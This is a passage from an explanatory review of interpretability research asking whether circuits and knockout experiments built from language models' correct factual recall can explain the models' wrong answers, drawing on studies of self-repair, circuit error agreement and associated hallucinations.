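| Strong competing answer | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Neither | 8,800 | 0 | 8,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 680 | 9,320 |

Failures of X explain 180 of the 680 errors, or about 26%. Blaming X for all of them would be wrong almost three quarters of the time, even though X is essential and its failure nearly always causes an error.

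In general, if $f$ is how often a problem occurs and $e$ is how often it then causes an error, the share of errors due to X is

$$\frac{f_X e_X}{f_X e_X + f_C e_C}$$

where $C$ stands for the competing answer. A knockout experiment gives an estimate of $e_X$ at best. It gives no information about $f_X$, because the experimenter disables X on every prompt. A more decisive knockout result would hardly change the answer: if every failure of X caused an error, its share would rise only from 26% to 29%. To explain half of the errors, X would have to fail on about 5.6% of queries instead of 2%.

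The studies of correct recall could not measure these frequencies because they left out wrong answers. The shares that Yu and colleagues report don't provide them either, because neither of their two classes covered cases where a competing answer beat the correct one.

### Two routes to the same margin

A model's top answer depends on how the right answer's logit compares with the others. We can define the margin as the logit of the right answer $o$ minus that of its best rival:

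$$M = \ell_o - \max_{o' \neq o} \ell_{o'}$$

The right answer comes first when $M$ is positive. Here are three invented cases:

| | Right answer | Best rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct recall | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| X disabled | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Rival gains support | 10 | 11 | −1 |

If knocking out X lowers the right answer's logit from 10 to 7 and produces an error, this shows that losing X can cause an error. It does not rule out a natural error in which X worked normally and the rival's logit rose to 11. We also can't use the output to distinguish these cases. If no other token has an appreciable probability, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. The right answer is 1 below the rival in both cases, so it gets about 27% in both.

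Many repairs would also work in both cases. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit gives 9 against 8 in one and 12 against 11 in the other, so the model answers correctly whatever the original cause. This makes it hard to treat successful fine-tuning as evidence for a diagnosis.

Now suppose that X fails and the rival gains support on the same prompt, for a score of 7 against 11. Restoring X gives 10 against 11, and removing the rival's extra support gives 7 against 8, so the answer is still wrong in both cases. A researcher who tested one change at a time would find that neither corrected the answer and might conclude that neither was a cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes this as a general weakness of interpretability methods, most of which change one thing and observe whether the output changes. Such tests can miss causes when several are each sufficient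 for the same effect.

Mueller also points out that this kind of dependence is generally not transitive in neural networks. Changing X may change a later state, and changing that state may change the answer, but changing X may still leave the answer unchanged. An explanation of errors that links one knockout result to the next therefore needs a test of the whole chain.

Neuropsychologists have long mapped functions of the brain by observing what patients lose after an injury. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to language models by trying to induce speech resembling two kinds of aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage. One method disabled attention heads, disabling more until a classifier judged that the model's story resembled the target disorder. This worked in 38 of 42 settings. Another method left the model intact and added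 a vector to its internal states. The paper reports that both methods can produce aphasia-like speech, so the symptom alone does not show whether something is missing or something has been added.

The analogy is also limited because a patient with aphasia has a known injury, whereas nobody has established that a model is damaged when it misremembers a fact. Researchers disagree on how closely the errors of deliberately damaged models resemble those of patients. The same paper cites one group that reproduced individual patients' errors in a picture-naming task and another that found no real resemblance.

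### What a sample of right answers leaves out

Suppose a researcher examines only the 9,320 right answers in the invented example. A strong competing answer appears in 500 of them, about 5%, compared with 74% of the errors. The model answered correctly in all 500 cases, because otherwise the query would not be in the sample. This is selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases by how they turned out and so removing those in which a certain cause had its effect.

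The same selection affects which components look important. Suppose a component Y adds 3 to the logit of a rival answer. In a typical correct response, Y might raise the rival from 4 to 7 while the right answer is at 10. Disabling Y then widens the margin from 3 to 6 and leaves the response unchanged. On another prompt, Y raises the rival from 8 to 11 and the model gets the fact wrong, so disabling Y would correct the error. But a search for components whose removal harms right answers will never select Y, because removing Y can only help those answers.

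Geva and colleagues wanted to know how a model produces the correct attribute, so they were right to study only correct predictions. But their result may not explain the incorrect predictions they excluded.

Some components look unhelpful in successful runs but matter in disturbed ones. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found such components in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models to judge statements true or false and kept only the pairs of statements that the models judged correctly, so the margin was positive at the start of every test. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Many other components wrote words about truth or falsity to the output, but had no effect on the verdict or worked against the correct one.

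Ahmad and colleagues then weakened the signal in the main neurons. Most of the other components opposed the verdict less, and began to support it when the disturbance was strong enough. One neuron's contribution in Qwen2.5-7B went from −5.7 to +8.7. Nobody could have predicted this from its role in undisturbed correct answers. But the strongest disturbances pushed activations well beyond the models' natural range, and the experiment did not include natural errors. The experiment shows that a component's importance in successful runs is a poor guide to its importance elsewhere, but it does not show which components matter when a model misremembers a fact.

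### Right answers that do not come from recall

A sample of correct answers can also include some that the model did not recall. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) gives the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model may continue with "Sweden" because it has stored Lindgren's birthplace, or because her name sounds Swedish.

The paper distinguishes four scenarios. In exact fact recall, the model has memorised the fact and retrieves it. In heuristics recall, it relies on a surface cue, such as the form of a name. In guesswork, it produces an answer of the right type but with little confidence. In generic language modelling, it continues a text without stating a fact.

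Saynova and colleagues searched the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly for three kinds of cue. The first was overlap between the answer and the subject's name, which they found in none of the prompts. To test for prompt bias, they replaced the subject with a word like "It" or "He" and checked whether the original answer was still among the model's ten most probable tokens. To test for name bias, they asked the model in which country or city the person's name is common. These tests flagged 510 prompts: 335 for prompt bias only, 155 for name bias only and 20 for both.

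They also used Wikipedia page views from 2019 to estimate whether the model was likely to have memorised each fact. About 365 prompts concerned subjects with a popularity score below 1,000, which made memorisation unlikely, and the tests for cues had already flagged 172 of these. This left about 478 prompts, or 40% of the sample, with a popular subject and no detected cue.

Some of the other prompts practically give the answer away. If a prompt ends "professionally plays the sport of ice", the next word is "hockey" whoever the subject is. In 22 cases, adding noise to the subject's name made the model's answer more probable, so we can't say those answers required successful enrichment of the subject.

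The 40% figure is only a rough estimate of exact recall. A flag means that a cue was available, not that the model used it, so a model that knows Lindgren's birthplace could still be flagged because of her name. On the other hand, Saynova and colleagues found that their tests miss some cues. They also couldn't test these prompts for guesswork, because that requires several wordings of each fact and the dataset has only one.

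They then built a dataset for each scenario, tailored to GPT-2 XL and to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. For exact recall, they kept correct answers about popular subjects if they detected no cue and the answer was among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings. For heuristics, they invented subjects that the model could not have memorised. For example, GPT-2 XL predicted that a nonexistent person called Balo Windhair was a Canadian citizen, apparently because of the prompt's wording. For guesswork, they used less popular subjects and kept answers that reached the top three for only one wording.

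Causal tracing gave a clear peak in the middle MLPs at the subject's last token only for exact recall. But when Saynova and colleagues combined 330 cases of exact recall with 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork, the average still showed the peak. Someone who saw only this average might attribute the same mechanism to all 1,000 cases, although the heuristics and guesswork cases, two thirds of the total, showed no clear peak on their own. Saynova and colleagues do not claim that this proves the original studies had mixed samples.

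The scenarios also differed under attention knockout. Blocking the final position's access to the subject lowered the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer by about 80% in exact recall, 40% in guesswork and 7% in generic language modelling, but did not lower it for heuristics. The early flow of information from the rest of the prompt mattered more in guesswork than in exact recall.

These comparisons don't isolate the difference between recalling a right answer and guessing one. Only the exact-recall set requires the answer to be right. The guesswork set includes wrong answers, such as "Russia" for the origin of Sonar Kollektiv, which comes from Berlin, and questions about invented people have no right answer. Confidence may also explain part of the difference, since the traces varied between high- and low-probability predictions of the same type. Still, the results are good evidence that an average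 over correct answers may not describe each of them.

A model that relies on a link between Italian-sounding names and Italy will give the right nationality for most people with such names, but the wrong one for a Swiss person called Rossi. It does the same thing in both cases. If we mistake its correct answers for recall, we may look for a failure of recall to explain its errors.

### Components that compensate for a knockout

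The effect of disabling X can also be misleading, because other components may respond to its absence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this during factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used CounterFact prompts that the model could answer correctly and measured each layer's importance in two ways.

One measure of a layer's effect was its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. The other was the fall in that logit after replacing the layer's output with its output from a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. We would expect it to be at least as large, because the replacement also removes any information that later layers would have used.

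The reason was that later layers compensated, which is generally called self-repair. When McGrath and colleagues removed the output of attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the removal. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

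In the margin example, later layers could completely hide the importance of X by compensating for its loss. If X contributes 3 to the right answer's logit and later layers restore 70% of that, disabling X lowers the logit only from 10 to 9.1. This is still above the rival's 8, so the model answers correctly. A researcher who saw only the final answer might decide that X was irrelevant.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. The paper defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied a lot between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's whole contribution, in which case removing the head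 improved the prediction.

Part of self-repair comes from normalization rather than from a backup system. Before computing the logits, the network divides its final state by a number proportional to the state's size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions become larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's contribution and have less to cancel when the head is removed.

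Rushing and Nanda also warn that an ablation can create internal states that no input would ever produce. Natural errors always start from an input, so knocking out X may cause errors at a higher or lower rate than natural failures of X do. For instance, a naturally failing X might support the wrong city instead of contributing nothing. The right answer would then lose support and a wrong answer would gain it, which could cause more errors than removing X altogether.

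The explanation of self-repair is still in dispute. Rushing and Nanda thought that it was unlikely to have a single one, while Ahmad and colleagues propose that the compensating components are already at work in the intact model. They write a component's contribution to the verdict as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the main neurons' signal: 1 in an ordinary run, 0 when the experimenters remove the signal, and −1 when they reverse it. If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component opposes the signal in normal operation, and this opposition fades as the signal does. Of 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at intermediate strengths fairly well.

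Ahmad and colleagues tested true-or-false judgement and chose the components for their connection with words about truth, so the result may not extend to factual recall. If it does, the harm done by a failure depends on how much of the signal is lost. Standard ablations remove an amount that varies from prompt to prompt, and a natural failure may remove a different amount.

Layers also counteract each other in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added in five of the seven open model families they tested, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. They did not find this in GPT-2, the model used in much of the research on correct recall. The effect of a knockout in GPT-2 may therefore be an unreliable guide to the effect of the same knockout in a newer model, even one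 of the same size.

### When the inference holds

Knowledge of correct recall can support a diagnosis of errors if several conditions hold:

- X fails on ordinary prompts often enough to account for a large share of the errors.
- A natural failure of X has roughly the same effect on the answer as the knockout did.
- Other causes of error are rare on the same prompts, or researchers have measured how common they are.
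- The right answers used to identify X came from the same process that the model uses on the prompts it gets wrong.

In the invented example, suppose a strong competing answer appeared on 0.5% of queries instead of 10%. It would cause 25 errors, and X would explain 180 of the 205 errors, or 88%. The knockout result would be the same as before, but the diagnosis would now be right most of the time.

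Inferring the cause of failure from success is safest in a system where no wrong answers compete with the right one. If a program looks up a fact in a table and prints the entry, and we know that every entry is correct, a wrong output means the lookup or the printing failed. Language models don't seem to work like this. In the additive account of recall, wrong answers receive support even when the model gets the fact right, so it can make an error without any component failing.

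The inference is much more useful as a source of hypotheses. A model like GPT-2 XL has 96 sublayers acting at every position in the prompt, and the studies of correct recall narrow the search to a few places, such as the early MLPs at the subject's last token. A knockout can also show that a failure there could cause an error, which is a good reason to check whether such failures happen on ordinary prompts. The hypotheses can also be tested. If poor enrichment causes an error, the state at the subject's last token should contain less information about the subject than it does for comparable questions the model answers correctly.

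Studies of correct recall identify the steps that lead to the right answer, so every hypothesis we draw from them is that one of those steps failed. The idea that a different answer simply outcompeted the right one has to come from elsewhere.

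## Do circuits mapped from correct answers reproduce a model's errors?

If an explanation of a model's right answers covers everything that determines its answers, it should also produce the model's wrong answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this with circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as explanations of particular behaviours. On the main task, when run by themselves in the usual way, the circuits reproduced nearly all of the model's right answers but well under half of its errors.

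The main task is to choose which of two names in a sentence receives an object. The others are completing the documentation of a Python function, subtraction, and multiple-choice science questions. The science questions require some stored knowledge, but the model answers only with a letter, and none of the tasks is a dedicated test of recalling facts about named entities. The results therefore bear only indirectly on factual recall. They bear even less directly on the largest systems of 2026, because the models tested range from very small ones to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

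### Choosing between two names

In the indirect object identification task, a model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, mapped a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The circuit has 26 attention heads, which together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

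Some early heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, here John) use this information to reduce the name movers' attention to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers take over when an experimenter disables the main ones.

Wang and colleagues did not exclude wrong answers, but GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99.3% of the prompts. They judged each component by its effect on the average difference between the two names' logits, so in practice they mapped how the model produces correct answers.

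Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by itself using mean ablation, which replaces the output of every excluded head with its average output over similar sentences. These sentences contained three unrelated names, so the averages held no information about which name was correct. The circuit kept 87% of the model's average logit difference. They knew the circuit was incomplete, because a targeted search found groups of heads whose removal reduced the circuit's performance far more than the full model's.

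### Correct agreement and error agreement

Zhang and colleagues fixed a set of candidate answers for each prompt, such as the two names, and took the candidate with the highest logit as the choice. Let $y(x)$ be the right answer to prompt $x$, $\hat{y}_M(x)$ the full model's choice and $\hat{y}_C(x)$ the circuit's choice. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit reproduces:

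$$A_{\text{ok}} = \Pr\left[\hat{y}_C(x) = \hat{y}_M(x) \mid \hat{y}_M(x) = y(x)\right]$$

Error agreement is the same share for the model's wrong answers:

$$A_{\text{err}} = \Pr\left[\hat{y}_C(x) = \hat{y}_M(x) \mid \hat{y}_M(x) \neq y(x)\right]$$

Error agreement requires the circuit to give the same wrong answer as the model. Suppose a model places a Ukrainian magazine in Russia. A circuit that answers "Ukraine" has left out whatever caused the error. A circuit that answers "Poland" also gets the fact wrong, but perhaps for a different reason, so it doesn't explain why the model answered "Russia".

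The name task has only two candidates, so the circuit and the model give the same wrong name whenever both are wrong, and choosing at random would match half of the model's errors. Error agreement well below 50% therefore means that the circuit systematically gives the right name where the model gives the wrong one.

The usual measure of a circuit is its faithfulness, which compares the average margin of the right answer over its best rival. Zhang and colleagues normalise this average, $\bar{m}$, as

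$$F = \frac{\bar{m}_C - \bar{m}_\emptyset}{\bar{m}_M - \bar{m}_\emptyset}$$

where $\emptyset$ is an empty circuit. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same average margin as the full model.

If errors are rare, a circuit can closely match the model on this average while reproducing almost none of them. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 test prompts. Suppose its margin was −1 on each of those, and a circuit's margin was +1 on them and equal to the model's on all other prompts. The circuit would reproduce none of the errors, but its average margin would be less than 0.02 above the model's. That difference would be easy to miss, since the model's average logit difference in the 2022 study was 3.56.

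### The results for GPT-2 small

Zhang and colleagues tested the hand-built circuit and circuits found by three automatic methods. ACDC removes connections that make little difference to the model's output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep during a separate training run. In this study, all three methods selected circuits to match the full model's output probabilities, whether or not the model was right.

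The table gives the results under mean ablation. The Edge Pruning figures are averages over three circuits.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

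The hand-built circuit scores well on the usual measure, with a faithfulness of 0.956, but it gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. It agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always gave the right name would agree on 99.1% and reproduce none of the model's errors.

The ACDC and Edge Pruning circuits score above 1, which means they favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. We would expect this if some of the discarded parts of the model usually reduce its preference for the right answer.

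The results depend partly on how the experimenters replace the discarded parts of the model. When they use activations from one other prompt (resampling) instead of an average, the hand-built circuit reproduces 40.6% of the model's errors, but its agreement with the model's correct answers falls to 91.2%. Some of the extra matches may occur because the circuit makes more mistakes of every kind. When they use constants learned to keep the circuit's output close to the model's (optimal ablation), the same circuit reproduces only 10.0% of the errors.

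In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, a follow-up from the same group, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that choosing circuits by faithfulness can also select the wrong one. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on four language-model tasks, none involving factual recall. On three of the tasks, they scored each circuit by how often it gave the model's own answer, even when that answer was wrong. The worse circuit scored higher on a standard faithfulness measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method.

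However, their measure combines the model's right and wrong answers. At GPT-2 small's usual error rate on the name task, their test set of 100 prompts would contain about one error. The published circuit agreed with the model on 99% of those prompts, but it could do so and still miss most of the model's errors.

### Were there too few errors to learn from?

A simple explanation would be that the discovery data contained very few errors. On the name task, the model got only 135 of the 13,000 discovery prompts wrong, about 1%. A method could ignore all of them and still match the model's output very well on average.

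Circuits also reproduce correct answers better than errors when the questions used to find them include many errors. Gemma-2, with 2 billion parameters, incorrectly answered 430 of the 1,119 science questions used for discovery (38.4%). A circuit that kept 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Restricting the sample to correct answers therefore can't fully explain why circuits miss errors, although it may well make the problem worse.

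Zhang and colleagues also gave errors more weight, making them half of the discovery objective in a separate experiment with ACDC on the name task. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because right answers are much more common than errors, the circuit would match about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer right answers out of 100,000 ordinary prompts. Discovery on 500 errors and 500 right answers gave a similar result, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

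Another possible explanation is that the model scores the wrong name only slightly above the next candidate, so any small difference between the circuit and the model could reverse the choice. If so, circuits should do equally badly on right answers with small margins. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing errors with right answers that had about the same gap between the model's top two candidates.

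Easy questions that the models answered by a wide margin explain much of the gap between right answers and errors on the science questions. On the harder set, one Llama-3.1 circuit reproduced 80.0% of all right answers, but only 46.7% of the right answers in the matched pairs, compared with 54.9% of the errors, so the original gap in that case came from the easy questions. For Gemma-2 on the easier set, however, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained in circuits that kept 5%, 10% or 20% of the connections.

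Margins explain much less of the gap between right answers and errors on the name task. Zhang and colleagues matched 805 of the 884 errors with right answers, and the hand-built circuit reproduced 94.9% of the matched right answers but 14.8% of the matched errors. For the EAP-IG circuit, matching narrowed the gap from 57.4 to 39.5 points.

The clearest exception comes from the documentation task, in which a four-layer model without MLPs predicts a function's next argument from 14 candidates and is wrong about 35% of the time. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers. When errors and right answers were matched on margin, the circuit's advantage on errors grew to 12.6 points. Luck can't explain the 69.4%, because random guessing would match only about 7% of errors.

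This shows that a circuit can reproduce a model's errors at least as often as its correct answers. But this circuit also failed to reproduce a third of the correct answers, and its faithfulness was only 0.651, so most researchers would probably have rejected it. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same circuit under optimal ablation, the usual pattern returned, and the circuit reproduced about 90% of the model's correct answers but 60.0% of its errors.

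### Restoring what the circuit left out

Low error agreement shows that a circuit is incomplete but doesn't identify the missing parts. Zhang and colleagues looked for the missing parts of the hand-built name circuit among 3,574 possible additions, each of which restored one attention head at one position in the sentence. Their search favoured additions that reproduced more errors, and penalised large extensions and any loss of more than half a point in correct agreement. It selected 63 additions.

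They then froze the extended circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, or from 32 matched errors to 169. Correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

Adding random heads in a similar arrangement gave error agreement between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. Restoring almost any heads therefore helps somewhat, and the median random extension achieved about a quarter of the extended circuit's improvement. Another comparison kept the original circuit and added a constant to the repeated name's logit, large enough to match the extended circuit's loss of correct agreement. This gave error agreement of only 20.4%. The extended circuit must therefore contain information about which prompts the model gets wrong, rather than a general preference for the wrong name.

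The loss is still more serious than 0.41 points suggests. The extension reproduces 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its right answers, so it agrees with the model on only 31 more prompts out of 26,000. Based on the reported percentages, it gives the wrong name on about 276 prompts that the model gets right, so only 38% of its wrong answers are errors that the model makes. This is still a clear improvement on 16% for the original circuit. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the search was meant to allow.

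With resampling instead of mean ablation, the same extension also raised agreement, from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on correct answers.

### How the omitted heads change the answer

Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 recovered errors in more detail and found that the omitted heads contributed to them in two ways, both of which affect how the name movers distribute their attention. An attention head computes a query at the position that receives information and a key at each position that could supply it. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to the key's position.

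One of the omitted computations changes the name movers' queries. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 small prefers "Courtney". The restored heads bring in information about the object, here the bone, which changes the output of the S-inhibition heads. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. When Zhang and colleagues transferred only the changed S-inhibition signal into the queries of the original circuit, the circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

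To test whether the object word mattered, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from it with the corresponding information from a prompt about a snack, leaving the rest of the computation running on the original prompt. The circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the S-inhibition signal at its earlier value, 68 of these corrections disappeared. The object word therefore acts largely through S-inhibition, but the other 39 corrections must involve another route. The experiment doesn't show which property of the object makes the difference.

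The other omitted computation changes the keys. Five heads in the first layer add information at the position of the right name, and later MLPs transform it. As a result, the ordinary name movers retrieve the right name less strongly, and the negative name movers retrieve it more strongly, which lowers its logit. Transferring only the changed keys at that position into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Changing the keys at other positions reproduced none.

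Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, 18 more than 137, at least 18 of the errors must appear after each intervention alone. Such overlap makes it hard to assign an error to a single cause.

In both cases, the heads that Wang and colleagues mapped help produce the wrong name, and they can be intact when they do. They receive inputs that the original circuit replaced with averages, and those inputs change which name the model predicts. Someone who had only the original circuit would probably look for a fault in the S-inhibition heads or name movers, and would have no reason to suspect the word "bone".

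A separate study also found that the failure rate varies with the object. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts of the same kind with eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" (93.3%) and on only 7.5% of the others. In five versions of the test with different random prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was at least 75%.

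These errors differ from those in the circuit study. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the text freely and counted anything except the right name as a failure, which gave an accuracy of only 79.7%. Some of the failures may be reasonable continuations, such as "the" after "gave the keys to".

They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an internal state into many more interpretable features. The feature most strongly associated with failure responded to the word "keys", though it usually represented cryptographic keys. Removing it didn't repair the errors, and accuracy on those prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature's association with failure therefore doesn't show that the model confused two senses of the word. The cause may lie in an earlier layer or in several features together.

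Even so, a circuit mapped from successes can help researchers find new errors. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause mistakes. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence and 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John's name instead.

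Wang and colleagues successfully predicted errors from what they knew about correct answers, but they acknowledge that one could have found these prompts without the circuit. They also don't fully understand the errors, because the S-inhibition heads behaved in a way they never had on the original sentences.

### A number-comparison error with a shared circuit

An earlier study, *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), seems to support the opposite conclusion. Sandoval examined why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes judges 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. The model made this error when the prompt used a question-and-answer layout, but answered correctly when the same question ended with "Answer:". Sandoval reports that the circuits for the correct and incorrect answers shared 100% of their primary connections.

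If that is right, a circuit found from the correct answer would contain all the main connections behind the error. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for GPT-2 small, where the mapped heads also took part in the errors. The same connections can carry different signals, and the inputs that cause an error may travel along weaker connections that an analysis of the "primary" ones leaves out. Running the shared circuit by itself would directly test whether it also outputs 9.11, but Sandoval does not report such a test.

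The evidence for complete overlap is also limited. It consists of one sentence in an appendix, which describes a "coarse-grained" analysis of one model and essentially one question. At a finer level, the overlap was sometimes much lower. Of the 20 sparse-autoencoder features examined for each answer at layer 7, the two runs shared only 2, though they shared 16 at layer 10.

Sandoval's main experiment was a repair. Transferring attention from the correct run to the incorrect one at layer 10 fixed the answer, and the reverse transfer caused the error. This is good evidence that attention at that layer matters for this question, but several details should make us cautious:

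- The paper states that the repair needs all 32 heads in the layer, and also that any 8 of the even-numbered heads are enough.
- The main text reports a 100% error rate for the question-and-answer layout, while the appendix gives the same layout as the example of a prompt that always works.
- Of the five pairs of numbers tested, only two produced the error, and the repair worked for one of them.

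The 1,000 trials behind the main result add little evidence, because the model ran with deterministic settings and probably repeated the same computation each time.

### What this means for factual recall

Nobody seems to have measured error agreement for a circuit that recalls facts. The closest study is Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, which built circuits in GPT-2 medium for relations such as a country's language. For factual relations, they used only facts for which the right answer was already among the model's ten most probable tokens. They scored each connection by how much the log probability of the right answer fell without it:

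$$S(e) = \log p_{\text{full}}(o) - \log p_{\text{without } e}(o)$$

and discarded the connection if the score was below a threshold. A connection that supports a competing answer at the expense of the right one has a negative score, so this method removes it.

They then tested the circuits on other facts. In some cases, the circuit did better than the full model:

| Relation | Full model: right answer in top ten | Circuit alone: right answer in top ten |
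|---|---|---|
| Country to language | 16% | 75% |
| Landmark to country | 16% | 36% |
| Person to native language | 50% | 76% |
| Country to capital city | 0% | 0% |

Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuits contain the relevant knowledge and that noise from other components interferes in the full model. That is plausible, but this noise may be why the model misremembers a country's language, and the circuit leaves it out. These figures don't include the top answers, so we can't calculate error agreement from them, but a circuit that so often improves on the model is unlikely to reproduce most of its errors.

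Later work on factual circuits uses similar standards. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) scores circuits by the right attribute's logit minus that of an attribute from a corrupted prompt. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) study factual errors in which a common association displaces a rarer one. But they want to repair these errors, so they adjust each circuit's size to make it as good as possible at giving the right answer, which also makes it worse at reproducing the mistake.

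The figures for the name task may not apply to factual recall. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name less than 1% of the time, while the models Yu and colleagues tested got at least half of the factual prompts wrong. The documentation task suggests that the gap can be smaller when errors are common, although the science questions show that it can persist.

The hand-built name circuit also kept all the MLPs and replaced only attention heads. In factual recall, the MLPs seem to supply much of the information about the subject, so a circuit has to specify which of them to keep. Researchers could therefore leave out an MLP that contributes to an error, but they can also search the MLPs for the error's source.

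## Can working recall machinery produce a wrong answer?

Suppose a model has learned a strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago. The link helps when someone asks where he taught law, but it could also lead the model to say that he was born there, when the right answer is Honolulu. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use an example like this to argue that some wrong answers come from the same internal process as right ones. (In their version, the link correctly tells the model where Obama studied. He actually studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, but the argument works equally well for teaching.)

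If they are right, a researcher who looks for a broken step behind such an error won't find one. Their experiments show that some errors depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. To learn how the wrong answer comes to outrank the right one, we have to turn to studies of competition between answers. The most detailed of these studies put the wrong answer in the prompt.

### Associated and unassociated errors

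Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They left out places because an answer could reasonably name a city, a state or a country, so the Obama example is only an illustration. They put the questions to two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the name in the question.

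To measure this, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and compared the model's output probabilities before ($P$) and after ($Q$), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if blocking the subject changes nothing and largest if the two distributions have no tokens in common.

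The threshold was the average shift for correct answers. An error with a larger shift counted as an associated hallucination, meaning the model relied on something it had learned in connection with the subject. All other errors counted as unassociated hallucinations.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

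Associated errors therefore made up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's.

Cheang and colleagues then interfered with each part of the recall pathway separately. They corrupted the states at the subject's tokens, blocked attention from the subject over five layers at a time, and corrupted the states at the last token. The same layers mattered for correct answers and associated errors, to about the same degree. Unassociated errors depended much less on the subject.

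Associated errors were also more common for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views, a rough guide to how often a person appears in the training data. In the least popular group, Llama gave 5% correct answers, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Unassociated errors were still more than twice as common as associated ones in the most popular group, but associated errors made up about 29% of all errors there, compared with about 1% in the least popular group.

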